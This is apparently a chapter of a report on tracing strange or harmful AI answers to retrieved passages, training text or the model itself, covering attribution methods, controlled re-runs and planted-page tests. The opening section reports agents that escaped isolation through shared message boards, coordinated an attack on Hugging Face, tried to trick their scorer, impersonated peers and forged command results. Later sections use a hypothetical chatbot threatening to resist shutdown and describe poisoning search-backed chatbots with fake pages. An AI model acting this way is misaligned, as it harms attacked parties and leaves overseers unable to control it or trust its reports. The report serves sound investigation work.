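### Messages from other agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to leave messages on a shared board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had exercises that were impossible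 to solve as instructed and hoped to learn how to trick the automatic scorer.

The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, had much of the information that the Moltbook posts lack. They knew the original task and had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They could often trace a message to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it.

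The messages affected what agents did. One long-running agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work derived from its assignments. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. Agents may have taken some messages for legitimate instructions. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases.

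But following orders only partly explains why agents joined. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Another AI model produced these counts, and the investigators didn't check them closely. Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Another agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, so reading the board didn't make joining inevitable.

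An agent that joins an attack after reading a message shows at least a willingness to join others in something it recognises as out of bounds, but this doesn't show that it would have started the attack. To estimate whether it would have, the investigators would need to give the same model the same exercise with an empty message board. They couldn't do this because they had no access to the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either.

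The answer is more complicated when the agents are copies of the same model. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were GPT-5.6 Sol. A message on the board was outside text to the agent reading it, but another copy of the same model had usually written it. If an agent behaved well once the message was removed, that would show that this agent needed encouragement, but the model would still be responsible for supplying it. The same result would count more in the model's favour if a person or a different model had written the message.

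When the participants are copies of the same model, their number is also a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. If one act doubled the odds that the model had some disposition, ten independent acts would multiply those odds by 1,024. But ten copies that followed the same message might do little more than double the odds, because any copy that read the message would probably have followed it.

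Behaviour is better evidence of a model's own disposition when it starts separately several times. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, and OpenAI said it erased those messages on 6 July. Two days later, agents set up two new boards, and the agent that started the larger one had no information about the other. The old messages can't have prompted this, so the model seems disposed to open such channels when it is stuck on a task. It may have learned to do this in training, where OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned boards since May.

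Even full transcripts need checking. Any agent could post under another's name, and one admitted impersonating another by accident. Some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, but at least one acted on a signed message without verifying it. About 7% of the transcripts contained command results that agents had forged, although all the forgeries the investigators found were small tests.

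The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read themselves. They found that it often accepted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they worry that its summaries were too charitable. Some of the agents it reviewed were copies of itself. GPT-5.6 Sol may have excused agents because it had read their own accounts of events. A human grader who saw only a cropped answer might make the opposite mistake and blame a model for words it had only quoted.

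## Tracing an answer to the passage behind it

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could often trace a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that read it, because they had the transcripts. Most people who look into a strange AI answer have far fewer records, and how far they can trace the answer depends mainly on what somebody saved at the time.

### What to save

A full record holds everything that went into the model and everything that came out: the conversation with its speaker markers, the system instructions, the search queries, the text the search step passed on, the model version and settings, and the complete output with its links and timestamp.

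Missing prompts and model versions caused some of the confusion about Grok. Outsiders could see its search queries, so they knew that the model itself had looked for Musk's posts.

The retrieved text is the hardest part to save. Web pages change. ResFrac added its note about the Onion only after the rocks answer had spread, so later visitors saw a clearer warning than Google's system had. Even an exact copy of a page may contain more than the model received, because many systems split documents into chunks, fetch the chunks that resemble the query, rank them again with another model and pass on only the highest-ranked ones.

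Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system of this kind and sorted its mistakes by the stage that caused them. In one case, the system split a document just after a sentence announcing a company's online booking platform. The model received only the text after the split, which mentioned "this user-friendly platform", and answered that the platform was not specified. In another, the search found a passage stating a defendant's eight-year sentence, but the second ranking put it below the cut-off, so the model never saw it.

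An investigator who had only the full documents would blame the model for overlooking both facts. A disclaimer at the top of a horror story could be missing from the chunks in the same way. The chunks can also show that the model made the error. When it said a patient had a history of Parkinson's disease, the text it had received mentioned no such history, so the error couldn't have come from the system's search.

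### Matching rare phrases

Once we have the text, the simplest test is to look for wording that the answer shares with a page. Bayes' rule applies here too, but the hypothesis is now that the model used the page, not that it has the disposition. Suppose a model that used the page would repeat a certain phrase 30% of the time. If the phrase is "it is important to note", a model that had never seen the page might write it 10% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only 3. If the phrase is so odd that a model without the page would write it once in 100,000 answers, the ratio is 30,000, which would raise the odds that the model used the page from 1 to 100 to 300 to 1.

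Invented details are especially good evidence that an answer came from a retrieved passage. An AI Overview repeated the pizza detail from Lily Ray's fake article within a day of publication, too soon for it to have come from training. The toaster story's 10 kg of bread is just as distinctive, but the story has been online for years, so that detail could also have come from training.

Investigators can easily give too much weight to the number of matching phrases. Five odd phrases from one sentence are hardly stronger evidence than two, because a model that copies the sentence will copy them all. A matching page may also be one of several copies, or a later news article quoting the bad answer, so it is important to compare the page's date with the answer's.

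Searching for matching words fails when the model has paraphrased the passage. It also fails for context-induced behaviour, where the page influenced the answer but never contained its words. Software can compare meanings instead, but a passage that resembles an answer may have had no effect on it.

### Citations and causes

Readers tend to expect two kinds of attribution from a link beside an answer, which *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) separates. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution identifies sources that caused the model to write it.

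A source can support an answer without causing it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* gives the example of a programming manual that correctly describes a command the model might already have known. A source can also cause an answer it doesn't support. Asked which stock exchange a company traded on, Leung and colleagues' model named the New York Stock Exchange because irrelevant passages had mentioned New York.

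A displayed link doesn't guarantee that the page supports the answer or that it influenced the wording. In Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, about 11% of the claims lacked clear support on the cited pages. Some systems also have a second model look for suitable sources after the answer is written, and those pages can't have influenced the wording.

Automatic checkers mostly test whether a passage supports a statement. The checker in *CiteEval* scored 0.99 out of 1 against human labels at recognising statements that rest on retrieved passages, and 0.92 on statements from other origins. One of its main errors was confusing retrieved material with the model's own knowledge. The human labellers could judge only from the text, so even a perfect score wouldn't show what caused a statement.

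### Removing passages at random

The direct way to find a cause is to take passages away and see whether the answer becomes less likely. ContextCite does this in four steps:

1. Split the context into passages, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, giving each passage an even chance of staying.
3. Calculate how likely the model is to write the original answer from what remains.
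4. Repeat with other random selections, then fit a formula that predicts the probability from the passages left in.

The third step doesn't require a new answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the software can feed it the old answer and multiply the probabilities of the tokens. The formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and v₁ is 1 if passage 1 stays in and 0 if it is removed. The left side, called the logit, converts the probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit, so the formula can add effects together. The constant b is the logit with no passages, and each weight w is the score of one passage.

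ContextCite fits the weights with Lasso, a standard technique that minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the context's 98 sentences accounted for most of the answer.

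Suppose a chatbot retrieves three passages: a forum thread full of insults (A), an article about rude chatbots (B) and a tram timetable (C). It then tells a user, "People like you deserve to fail." Removing C doesn't change the answer, so the table omits C.

| Passages left in | Probability of the original answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95.3% | 3 |
| A only | 88.1% | 2 |
| B only | 4.7% | −3 |
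| Neither | 1.8% | −4 |

The thread adds 6 to the logit whether or not the article is there, and the article adds 1. The scores are therefore about 6, 1 and 0, though the penalty would shrink them slightly. The thread scores high even if it doesn't contain the chatbot's sentence, so this method can detect context-induced behaviour that a phrase search would miss.

However, the scores concern only one exact sentence. Without the thread, the chatbot might be very unlikely to write those words and quite likely to write others that are just as hostile. A high score for the thread explains the sentence, but it doesn't show that the model would avoid hostility without the thread. Somebody has to check that by reading what the model writes without it.

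### How well the scores work, and what they cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries, mainly with two small open models. With only 32 random selections, it did at least as well as other methods at finding sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. Those methods included similarity of meaning and attention weights, the numbers inside the model that govern how much it draws on each earlier token. Attention worked nearly as well as ContextCite for one model and poorly for the other. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

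Thirty-two selections take about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. The calculations can run in parallel, and their results can be reused for every sentence in the answer. The number of selections needed grows slowly with the length of the context, because it depends mostly on how many passages matter.

The method fails on some answers. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may appear to have no source, because it follows from the first. Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to someone else.

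Duplicate passages cause a more serious problem. Ignoring the article, suppose a second copy of the insulting thread replaces the tram timetable. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the answer, because the model still has the other. A method that removes one passage at a time would score both copies at zero, and the chatbot would seem to have produced the insult unaided.

Random removal works better with two copies, since a quarter of the selections exclude both. The fitted formula gives each copy a score of about 3, half the real effect of 6. With ten copies, only one selection in 1,024 excludes them all, so there is about a 97% chance that none of 32 selections does, and the scores would be close to zero.

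Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure and suggest holding back some selections to check the formula's predictions. But with ten copies, nearly all of the held-back selections would also contain one, so the check could easily miss the problem. It is safer to group near-identical passages and remove them together, which matters for stories such as Ray's false September update that spread through many websites.

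A passage that clearly supports the answer can also score low because the model could have produced the answer without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* treats this as a failure, since a system that discarded low-scoring passages would lose good evidence. But a low score is the right result when deciding what to blame, because a page isn't responsible for a claim the model would have made anyway. Recalculating the answer's probability with every passage removed helps distinguish this case from hidden copies. If the answer stays likely, the model didn't need the passages. If its probability collapses, several passages probably supported the same answer, so removing any one of them had little effect.

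### Faster methods

Researchers have since tried to get similar scores with less computation. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove one sentence at a time and measure how far the model's probabilities for each token of the answer shift. Across three sets of questions and four small models, they report an average accuracy gain of about 10.7% over earlier methods, and up to three times the speed. ContextCite with 32 selections takes less computation when the context has more than 32 sentences. The accuracy figure measures how often the method picked the sentence that the datasets list as the correct evidence, so it partly rewards finding a sentence that supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. The method can also miss a sentence the model used if another sentence repeats it, because removing only one of them may barely change the probabilities.

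*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) returns to attention weights with a method called AT2, which learns which of the model's many sets of attention weights predict the effect of removing text. AT2 can then score an answer in less than half the time it takes to run the model over it once, and the results are about as good as those from at least 32 removals. The learning stage takes roughly 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite needs to analyse 2,000 answers. It is worthwhile for a company that checks answers every day, but not for somebody investigating a single incident.

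Some methods are still slow on long contexts. *TracLLM* (2025) searches them step by step for the responsible passages, but it takes hundreds of seconds per answer according to *AttnTrace* (2025), a competing method that uses attention. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time partly by testing the removal of passages on a smaller model, which makes its scores less faithful to the original model.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical result that could help. If the model's response changes smoothly enough as text is partly suppressed, the number of runs needed to estimate the effect of removing each token depends on the error ε that the investigator will accept, not on the length of the context. The number grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, so cutting the error to a tenth takes somewhat more than ten times as many runs. The paper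 also proves that no method of the same general type can do substantially better. Its experiments used a model with only about a billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the smoothness assumption holds for large models.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares several of these tools. The researchers measured how much the context improved Llama 3 8B's accuracy, then removed the passage each tool ranked highest. This eliminated 75% of the improvement for TracLLM, 38% for ContextCite and AttriBoT, and 6% for TokenShapley. Removing TracLLM's top three passages eliminated only 38%. Taking away more evidence shouldn't help the model, so these figures are probably noisy and a poor basis for choosing between the tools.

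The researchers also compared each method's rankings before and after they trained the model on relevant material. Agreement between the before and after rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. An investigator should therefore be cautious about scores for a famous page that the model has probably seen in training.

### Reading the model's internal states

Another approach is to look inside the model while it writes. The classifier that Brink and colleagues trained to tell context from parametric knowledge is a probe that reads the numbers the model computes at each layer. It doesn't identify the passage behind an answer.

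The researchers built the training data, called AttriWiki, from Wikipedia passages, picking out names of people, places and other things. They tested in three ways whether the model could produce each name without the passage. If it succeeded even once, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to complete a sentence about it from memory. If it failed every time, they left the name in for the model to read.

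On articles it hadn't seen in training, the probe scored about 0.92 out of 1 at the first token of the answer and about 0.95 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.66. The wording of the passages therefore reveals part of the difference, but the internal states add a lot of information.

The probe's accuracy was also at least 0.92 on two other sets of questions. One set always came with a paragraph containing the answer and the other never did, so the probe could have succeeded just by detecting a paragraph. Brink and colleagues ruled this out by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant paragraphs. The probe still classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory. It did worse when a planted statement contradicted the model's memory, scoring between 0.77 and 0.81. On a category about companies, which AttriWiki barely covers,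 scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63.

The test most relevant to an investigator used decoys, which were unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the right answer word for word. This resembles an incident in which a retrieved page contains the disputed words but the model may have known them anyway. On the decoys, the probe's accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72%, so it wrongly attributed about 28% of the answers to the context. On ordinary paragraphs, when the context had supplied the answer, the probe was right about 98% of the time.

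If those rates carried over to an incident, a verdict of "context" would multiply the odds that the page was the source by only about 3.5, while a verdict of "memory" would divide them by about 31. The real difference in how informative the two verdicts are may be smaller, because the researchers didn't check that every decoy was irrelevant and the model may have used some of them.

Each model needs its own probe, and an updated model may need a new one. This is inexpensive: adding a model to AttriWiki cost $2.33 in fees and took about ten hours on one graphics processor. The main limitation is that the probe works on names and short factual answers. It could help explain where a chatbot got the name of a nonexistent cat, but nobody has shown that it can explain a threat.

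### Matching answers to training text

If no retrieved passage accounts for an answer, an investigator can search the training text. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It looks for long, unusual stretches of an answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training text, and shows the documents that contain them.

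A match shows only that the model could have learned the words from that document. A well-known quotation may appear in thousands of documents, and the model would probably still repeat it if any one of them had been missing. The model could also have learned a claim from paraphrases, which an exact search can't find, so the absence of a match doesn't prove that the model invented the claim.

Proving that a training document influenced an answer would require retraining the model without it, which is impractical for a large model. Researchers therefore estimate the influence, often from gradients, which indicate how training on a document would change the model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested such estimates on models that had received extra training on invented facts, so the researchers knew which documents had taught each fact. The estimates consistently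 got worse when several documents repeated the same fact or when the collection included distracting documents. Repetition therefore makes the source harder to identify in training data, much as it does among retrieved passages. A different way of calculating the gradients improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate test that involved retraining.

### What outsiders can use

Most alarming answers come from closed products, whose owners publish neither the model nor its training text.

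| Method | What it requires | Can an outsider use it on a closed product? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases | The answer and copies of likely pages | Yes, if somebody saved the pages |
| Checking citations | The answer and the linked pages | Yes, but only to test support |
| ContextCite | The full context and the probability of a fixed answer | Rarely |
| AT2 and probes | The model's internal states | No |
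| OLMoTrace | The training text | No |

Some companies let developers send documents directly to a model. An outsider can then remove passages and count how often the model still makes the claim, which gives a rough substitute for the missing probabilities. This tests the model but not the whole product, which may add its own instructions and select different chunks.

ContextCite can be run instead on an open model, where every probability is available, but the scores would describe that model rather than the one that gave the alarming answer. AttriBoT found that even a smaller stand-in for the original model gives less faithful results, so an unrelated model is a poor guide to which passage led to the answer.

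## Re-running an incident with the retrieved text controlled

To find out what a model would have written without a passage, an investigator has to remove the passage, run the model again and read the new answers, because a passage score can't show this.

Suppose the managers of an office block give their tenants a chatbot with web search. A tenant asks the chatbot whether anybody can switch it off, and it answers, "I would lock the doors first." One of the pages it retrieved is a satirical interview in which a talking building makes the same threat. The chatbot may have repeated the building's threat, the interview as a whole may have led it to play a menacing building, or it may make threats like this whatever it reads.

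### What to run

With a full record of the incident, the investigator can vary only the retrieved text between conditions and keep everything else the same, including the instructions and the exact model version.

| Condition | What the model receives | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages | The saved text | Whether the incident happens again |
| Passage removed | The saved text without the building's threat | How much depends on that passage |
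| Unrelated pages | The same amount of text about, say, gardening | Whether any retrieved text has the same effect |
| No retrieval | No pages | What the model does without outside documents |
| Live search | Whatever the search finds today | Whether users can still get the answer |
| Satire label | The saved text, with a note that the interview is satire | Whether the model takes account of the label |

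Before the first run, the investigator should decide to count any answer in which the chatbot threatens, in its own voice, to resist being switched off. A threat to stop the lifts should count, because it is just as alarming as the original sentence, but a summary that only reports the building's threat should not. Whoever grades the answers should see the tenant's question but not know which condition produced each answer.

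Each run should start a new conversation and use the original randomness settings. With randomness turned off, a hundred runs may all produce the same answer and give no more information than one. It also helps to run the conditions in shuffled order, because a company can update a model without notice, and an update halfway through would otherwise affect some conditions more than others.

Removing a passage shortens the context and can break the sentences around it, so neutral text of the same length should take its place. Any copies of the threat elsewhere in the pages must also be removed. The unrelated pages should be as long as the originals, unlike those in RAG-Safety-Bench's published example.

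### Three patterns of results

The table shows three invented sets of results. Each figure is the number of answers containing a threat in 100 runs.

| Original pages | Passage removed | Unrelated pages | No retrieval | Most likely source of the threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 3 | 1 | 1 | The passage, which the chatbot relays |
| 62 | 55 | 4 | 3 | The rest of the retrieved text |
| 62 | 60 | 58 | 57 | The model |

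If removing the passage cuts the threats from 62 to 3, the difference is 59 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs with a threat, 0.62 and 0.03, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, both 100. The square root comes to about 0.051, so the interval is 59 plus or minus 10 points, or about 49 to 69. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

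These counts show that the threats depend on the passage. A passage that provoked threats without containing any would produce the same counts, so the investigator also has to check that the threats match the passage before concluding that the chatbot is relaying it.

If 55 threats remain after the removal, the passage made little difference. The drop of 7 points has an interval of about −7 to 21, so it could easily be chance. The investigator would need about 770 runs of each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of that size. Replacing the original pages with gardening pages nearly eliminates the threats, however, so something else in the original pages must be causing them, perhaps the building's first-person voice. This would be context-induced behaviour, unless the investigator has overlooked another copy of the threat.

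If the chatbot makes 57 threats with no pages retrieved, the interview isn't necessary to produce them, and blaming the satirist would be a mistake. The managers' system prompt is still in the context, though, and it might include an instruction to play a grumpy doorman. Another set of runs with a plain system prompt would test this. The investigator should also try other questions before concluding that the model has a disposition to resist being switched off, since Grok responded quite differently when a user replaced "you" with "one".

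Real results may be less tidy. If the counts were 62, 32, 30 and 30, the passage would roughly double the number of threats, but the model would still make about 30 without it. Blocking the page would then be worth doing, but it wouldn't prevent the remaining threats.

If the no-retrieval runs instead produced no threats, the model might still make them occasionally. If its true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing none in 100 runs would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result rules out only rates above roughly 3%. A chatbot answering 10,000 such questions a month at a 3% rate would make about 300 threats.

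If the threat never appears in the re-runs with the original pages, the investigator hasn't reproduced the incident, and the other conditions can't explain it. The threat may be so rare that it takes thousands of runs to reappear, or the saved record may lack something the model received.

The satire label tests whether the model makes threats because it mistakes satire for sincere text. If adding the label cuts the threats from 62 to 5, the model can handle jokes that are labelled as jokes, and the best fix may be to make sure the search step passes such labels on. If 58 threats remain, the model repeats jokes as its own statements even when the context labels them as jokes.

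### Instructions that change along with the documents

Comparing runs with and without retrieval can mislead if the instructions also differ. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested how tampering with retrieved passages affected a compressed Llama 3.1 8B's answers to factual questions. The model was told to answer only from the passages and to write "Not enough information" if they didn't contain the answer. The study also included three conditions without tampering, each run 147 times.

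| What the model received | Correct answers | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from an ordinary search | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| True passages on other subjects | 0% | 100% |
| No passages | 83.7% | 0% |

The model scored 0% with passages on other subjects and 83.7% with no passages, though neither context gave it useful information. The gap came from the instructions. With the irrelevant passages, the model was told to answer only from the passages, and it followed that instruction every time. That instruction makes no sense without passages, so in the closed-book runs Fasolino told the model to use its own knowledge.

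Someone who saw only the result for irrelevant passages might conclude that the model knew none of the answers, when it knew most of them. The same kind of instruction can hide misbehaviour, as it may have done in RAG-Safety-Bench. The office chatbot might make no threats when given gardening pages only because it had been told not to answer without relevant pages.

The model was also about six points more accurate with no passages than with ordinary search results. Fasolino acknowledges that the difference in instructions makes the exact size of this gap unreliable, but some of the errors are easy to understand. For example, the model had learned that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but when the search found no passage about it, the model followed its instructions and declined to answer.

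To separate the two effects, an investigator can vary the instructions and the documents independently. For each set of documents, including the empty one, the investigator does one batch of runs under the product's own instructions and another under instructions that make sense in every condition, such as to use the pages if they help and otherwise to answer from memory. Afendulev and colleagues used an instruction of this kind in their experiment with capital cities.

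Instructions can change which source appears to be at fault. *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. On one set of questions, 16.4% of answers were wrong because the model stuck to its memory, and 7.1% because it took the wrong answer from the documents. With a prompt that pressed the model to follow the documents, these figures became 9% and 14.1%. The total barely changed, from 23.5% to 23.1%, but most of the errors now came from the documents. An investigator who re-ran an incident with a prompt that was stricter about following the documents than the original could easily blame them for an error that had come from memory.

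### Checking the experiment itself

An earlier version of Fasolino's study had no true control because a programming error altered one passage even when the setting called for none. The model gave 115 correct answers with unaltered passages and 102 in the faulty control, where the passages should also have been unaltered.

For the new version, Fasolino gave the model identical prompts twice and got 115 correct answers the first time and 114 the second. The wording differed in 11.6% of the pairs, but neither set was clearly better. An investigator can do the same check by running the original pages twice, as if they were two separate conditions. A large difference between the two runs would mean that something other than the retrieved text was changing.

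Checking that an edit actually changed the text is also important. Fasolino's program created false passages by swapping names, changing numbers or inserting words such as "never". Its attempts to change a number in all three passages succeeded only 6% of the time, because most passages had no suitable number. Similarly, a program that deletes one specific phrase will do nothing if the page words the threat differently, so the "passage removed" condition will still contain the threat.

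Fasolino therefore analysed the results by the number of passages the program had actually changed. One false passage made the model miss 35.7% of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, and three made it miss 72.0%.

Many of these lost answers contained no false claim. With three false passages, 62.9% of the model's answers declined to commit to anything and 15.2% repeated a planted falsehood. The two groups overlapped, and across all tampered runs, more than half of the answers that repeated a falsehood also declined to commit, for example by quoting the false detail and then calling the evidence insufficient. A grader should therefore record repetition and endorsement separately.

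### Errors that accurate pages cause

Retrieval can cause errors even when every page is accurate, so an investigator shouldn't attribute all of them to a false page. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) first asked two models 100 questions about common misconceptions, without any documents. GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then took the questions each model had answered correctly and measured how often that model got them wrong after reading three passages.

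The accurate passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones. Yigit-Sert saved every set in advance and gave both models the same text, so changes in a search engine couldn't affect the comparison.

| Passages | GPT-4o's correct answers lost | Llama's correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 accurate | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 2 accurate, 1 false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 1 accurate, 2 false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
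| 3 false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

GPT-4o lost 56.8% of its correct answers when given false passages, but it also lost 37.8% when given accurate ones, so the falsehoods added only 19 points. If the study had compared false passages only against no retrieval, the falsehoods would have appeared responsible for the whole loss. The samples are also small. Llama's apparent jump from 47.9% to 58.3% with a second false passage is a difference of five questions.

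The errors seem to have differed in kind, however. Yigit-Sert scored the confidence of each wrong answer as 0 for hedged, 1 for neutral or 2 for assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher on average after three false passages than after accurate ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the wrong answers after accurate passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. Many probably said that the passages didn't settle the matter, which Yigit-Sert's method would have marked as wrong because they didn't give the right fact.

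False passages led to confident mistakes. One model correctly answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed its answer to 97 billion after reading one. To find out where a claim like that came from, an investigator should count how often it appears in each condition, because the total number of errors also includes answers in which the model was merely unsure.

Selection may also have contributed to the 37.8%. The analysis kept questions the model had answered correctly without documents, and some of those answers may have been lucky. The model might have got those questions wrong on a second attempt even without documents. Repeating the closed-book run would show how often this happens.

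People share an answer because it is unusually strange, so a second run will tend to produce a milder one even if nothing has changed. An investigator shouldn't take a single normal answer as evidence that removing a page has fixed the problem.

### Sorting errors from the record alone

Hundreds of runs are a lot of work for a company that receives complaints every day. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a rule for sorting wrong answers without re-running them. In its example, an insurance assistant wrongly tells an employee that a policy covers damage from a burst geyser (water heater). The model may never have received the clause excluding such damage, or it may have received the clause and contradicted it.

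Their rule uses two scores. Context recall measures whether the retrieved text contains what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether that text supports the answer. The scores lead to one of three verdicts:

- If recall is low, the search failed, whatever the faithfulness.
- If recall is adequate and faithfulness is low, the model failed.
- If both are adequate, the supposed right answer or the grader may be wrong, and a person should look at the case.

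Darapaneni and colleagues tried the rule on 600 simulated wrong answers whose causes they had chosen. It attributed 306 to the search and 260 to the model, and left 34 undetermined. It matched the chosen causes 91% of the time. Accuracy in a working product could be lower, because another model would have to estimate both scores and would make mistakes.

The rule suits the insurance question because that question has a right answer and a specific clause contains it. Misbehaviour often has no equivalent. For example, nobody can identify a passage that a chatbot needs to read to avoid threatening a tenant.

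The rule could easily give the wrong result for the office chatbot. If the retrieved pages don't explain how to switch the chatbot off, recall is low, and the rule attributes the threat to the search even if the chatbot makes the same threat in 57 of 100 runs without any pages. If the pages include both those instructions and the interview, a threat copied from the interview could score well on both measures, so under the rule it might not count as an error.

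For misbehaviour, an investigator should ask instead whether the context contained the objectionable statement, and whether the behaviour continues without the suspected text.

| Did the context contain the statement? | Does the behaviour continue without the suspected text? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Relayed content |
| No | No | Context-induced behaviour |
| Yes or no | Yes | Model-originated behaviour |

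A saved record is enough to answer the first question. The second requires more runs, but a company could save effort by reserving them for the most serious complaints.

### Live searches after an incident becomes news

Only a live search tests the product that people use, but the investigator can't control what it retrieves. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain's fake page about eating hot dogs shows how quickly the results can change. In February 2026, after his story came out, Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reported that Google's overview no longer named any champion when the site tried similar questions. With further prompting, the overview mentioned a "misinformation case" involving a reporter it didn't identify.

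ChatGPT first produced a hypothetical ranking of famous technology journalists. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT named Germain but described his title as fake. It linked to his page and to several follow-ups, including his own post about the experiment.

Gizmodo took the new answers as a sign that the companies had probably made changes. *Cum faci AI-ul să mintă*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that Google announced policy changes after the criticism. But ChatGPT might have given its new answer without any fix, because the web now contained articles explaining the hoax. To find out what caused the new answer, an investigator could give the current model only Germain's original page. If it still called him the champion, the correction must have come from the new articles or from a change to the search, and the model would be just as easy to fool with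 another fake page.

The failed attempt to repeat the SCP searches left the same uncertainty, and ordinary changes in search rankings can add to it.

### Planted pages as a test of live products

Outsiders can't remove a page from Google's index, but they can still run a causal test on a closed product by publishing a new page. If they invent a detail that exists nowhere else, publish it and then find it in an AI answer, the detail almost certainly came from their page.

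Germain's experiment worked well partly because the claim he invented was so specific. He wrote on his page that he had eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, which doesn't exist. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he was following up a tip that a single article could easily influence chatbots. Google's Gemini repeated his text almost word for word.

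He also ran a rough version of the satire-label test. According to Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT e Gemini si bevono le bufale online, la dimostrazione*, chatbots sometimes suggested that the page might be a joke, so he added the sentence "this is not satire", and they then accepted it. This suggests that the models had detected signs of a joke but gave too much weight to the page's claim to be serious. It is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the chatbots hadn't always suggested a joke before he added the sentence.

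Anthropic's Claude didn't repeat the claim. Punto Informatico credits it with resisting the hoax, but Gizmodo says it may just have been slower to find the page. Products can also treat the same parody differently. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made-up disease as medical fact* reports that Google's overview presented "Kyloren syndrome", from a spoof scientific paper, as a real condition, while ChatGPT's search identified the paper as a parody.

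A second test, involving a false Google update in March 2026, provides weaker evidence about cause. Jon Goodey, who works in search engine optimisation, was using AI to write a newsletter when he noticed that the AI had invented a core update. He published the mistake in a LinkedIn article to see whether anyone would challenge it. According to Search Engine Journal, the article reached the first page of Google's results for "Google March update 2026", and an AI Overview presented the update as fact.

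Goodey's article probably caused the overview, but a model had already invented the same update once without the article. Another model could have done the same if a user asked about the update by name, just as Google's overviews invented meanings for sayings that don't exist. The name was also a poor choice for a lasting test because Lily Ray's account of fake updates mentions a real core update in March 2026, so a later search could find pages about both the real update and the fake one.

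### Larger tests with planted pages

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, used a more careful procedure on ten AI search products. They put distinctive names, phrases or figures in their posts as markers and searched repeatedly over time. When they posted about a concept they had made up, eight of the ten products cited the posts within seven days. The fastest took about 24 hours and the slowest more than five days, so a single search on the second day would have missed some of these citations.

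The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to publish a made-up research topic. The company put 13 posts on five websites, and one AI search product cited one of them within an hour. Its answer contained markers that hadn't appeared in any of the searches the researchers ran before the purchase, which shows that the product wasn't already producing them for some other reason.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied 56 data voids and published one page for each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a sceptical, excited or neutral tone, and sorted the answers by what happened to the page.

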